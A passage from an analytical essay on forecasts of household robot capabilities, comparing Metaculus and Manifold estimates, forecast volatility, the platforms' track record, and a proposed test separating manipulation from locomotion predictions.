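| Robots fold laundry for consumers | June 2026 | 84% by early 2031 |
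| Humanoids commonplace in the US | June 2026 | 40% by early 2031 |
| Reliable, general household robot | October 2025 | Median August 2032 |
| Robot on sale that can change a baby's nappy | October 2025 | Median July 2041 |

The coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, so it tests general competence at moving around and handling objects. If robots pass it by 2028, forecasters will have been right to be confident, and the claim that people always expect robots to do open-ended physical work sooner than they actually do will look weaker.

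The two household-robot forecasts disagree. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), the page for the nappy question, also gives a range of April 2029 to June 2038 for the household robot. If that range covers the middle half of the probability, as is usual on the site, the forecast implies about a 30% chance of success before 2030. Two months later, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a Manifold market, gave a 49% chance. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap. Holson's estimate of at least six years is closer to the Metaculus median.

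Forecasters can also change their minds quickly. The Metaculus (2024) forecast for the cheap robot that learns from video rose from a 45% chance in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. Anyone who scores these forecasts later will need to fix the forecast date in advance, or they could choose whichever number makes the error look larger. Other forecasts change too slowly. In October 2025, the range for the kindergartner question still began in April 2025, which had already passed. This suggests that some users hadn't returned to update their answers.

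These platforms have a reasonable record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, in which the site's forecasts clearly beat a simple rule based on past frequencies. The advantage was about 30% smaller on the 56 questions about AI.

Most of the household forecasts are still far from coming true. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the index's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Figure's robots did much better in unfamiliar homes in September, but the company had chosen the three chores.

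Almost all of these questions involve hands, so they can show whether people still overestimate progress in manipulation but not whether they underestimate progress in locomotion. The closest to a pure locomotion question on AI Digest's list is whether AI-controlled drones will fight each other over Ukraine, which depends on the war as much as on flying skill. A proper test would pair questions with matching standards. For example, forecasters could predict when a robot will walk through 30 unfamiliar homes without a fall or a collision, and when a robot will clear the table in the same 30 homes without breaking anything.

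The 2022 survey offers an earlier but smaller test. Its respondents gave both laundry and LEGO a median date of 2027, and their date for the race was about six years too late. If robots meet both manipulation milestones in 2027, the survey will not have overpredicted manipulation and will show no split. If they meet neither, it will show a wide split within a single group of respondents. On current evidence, a mixed result is most likely, with laundry on time and LEGO late.
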